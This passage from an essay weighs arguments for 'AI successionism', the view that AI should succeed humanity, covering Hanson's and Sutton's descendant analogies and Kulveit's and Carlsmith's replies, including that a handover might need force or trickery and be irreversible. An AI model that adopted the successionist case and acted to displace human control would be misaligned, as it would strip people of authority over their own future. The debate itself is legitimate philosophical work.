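Hanson's argument also combines the two views of what a society is. On the role-based view, a civilization could continue in AI systems that speak its languages and do its science. But the word "descendants" belongs to the member-based view, on which newcomers are successors only if existing members recognize them. A novelist's books may be her descendants in Hanson's broad sense, but they don't inherit her house. To claim that people owe AI what they owe their children, Hanson needs to show that AI systems are recognized successors, but he assumes this when he calls them descendants.

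Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), makes a similar comparison. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children until "they grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different. Good parents do let their children run their own lives, but that doesn't require giving the children power over their parents. Parents who hand over the family farm have also usually chosen to do so.

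The best argument on this side is that people today who insist that the future must share their values may be claiming a power that no earlier generation had. An Englishman of 1500 would have been horrified by modern views on religion and marriage, but hardly anyone thinks he had a right to prevent them. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes Hanson's criticism seriously for a related reason. He thinks we should be wary of anyone who wants extreme control over the future, including people who want it because they mistrust AI.

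Kulveit's essay is mostly about why successionism, his name for the belief that AI should succeed humanity, might spread. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think well of themselves. A story in which AI is humanity's worthy heir removes this conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. One commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, because a comforting belief may still be true. Kulveit says he isn't addressing whether the idea is correct, though he thinks it is false and dangerous.

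Kulveit gives his counter-arguments in an appendix. The best is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a handover to AI would probably require force or trickery, which is again the member-based view. He also argues that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to bring us here. This argument is weaker, because those generations would have disapproved of much of what their descendants did, and because it assumes that only human descendants could honour their efforts.

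People on Kulveit's side also need to explain why distant human descendants count as "us" and AI systems don't, since humans living ten thousand years from now may have values as foreign to ours as any machine's. A defender of the member-based view can reply that an unbroken chain of recognized successors connects us to those humans, but people could one day recognize AI systems as successors too.

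*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows for this. It classifies human extinction as existential because it assumes that humanity's prospects would end with the species. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects, it says, would have to define continuity and revise the classification. Even then, a civilization made up only of AI might have little value if its members can't feel anything, since nothing that happened in it would be good or bad for them.

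Kulveit accepts that some wiser future humanity might choose to hand its roles to AI, which gives him a practical argument for waiting. A town that keeps its council for another fifty years can still hand it to AI then, but may be unable to take it back afterward. People could die if waiting kept AI doctors out of the hospital, but a town can hand over its hospital and keep its council.
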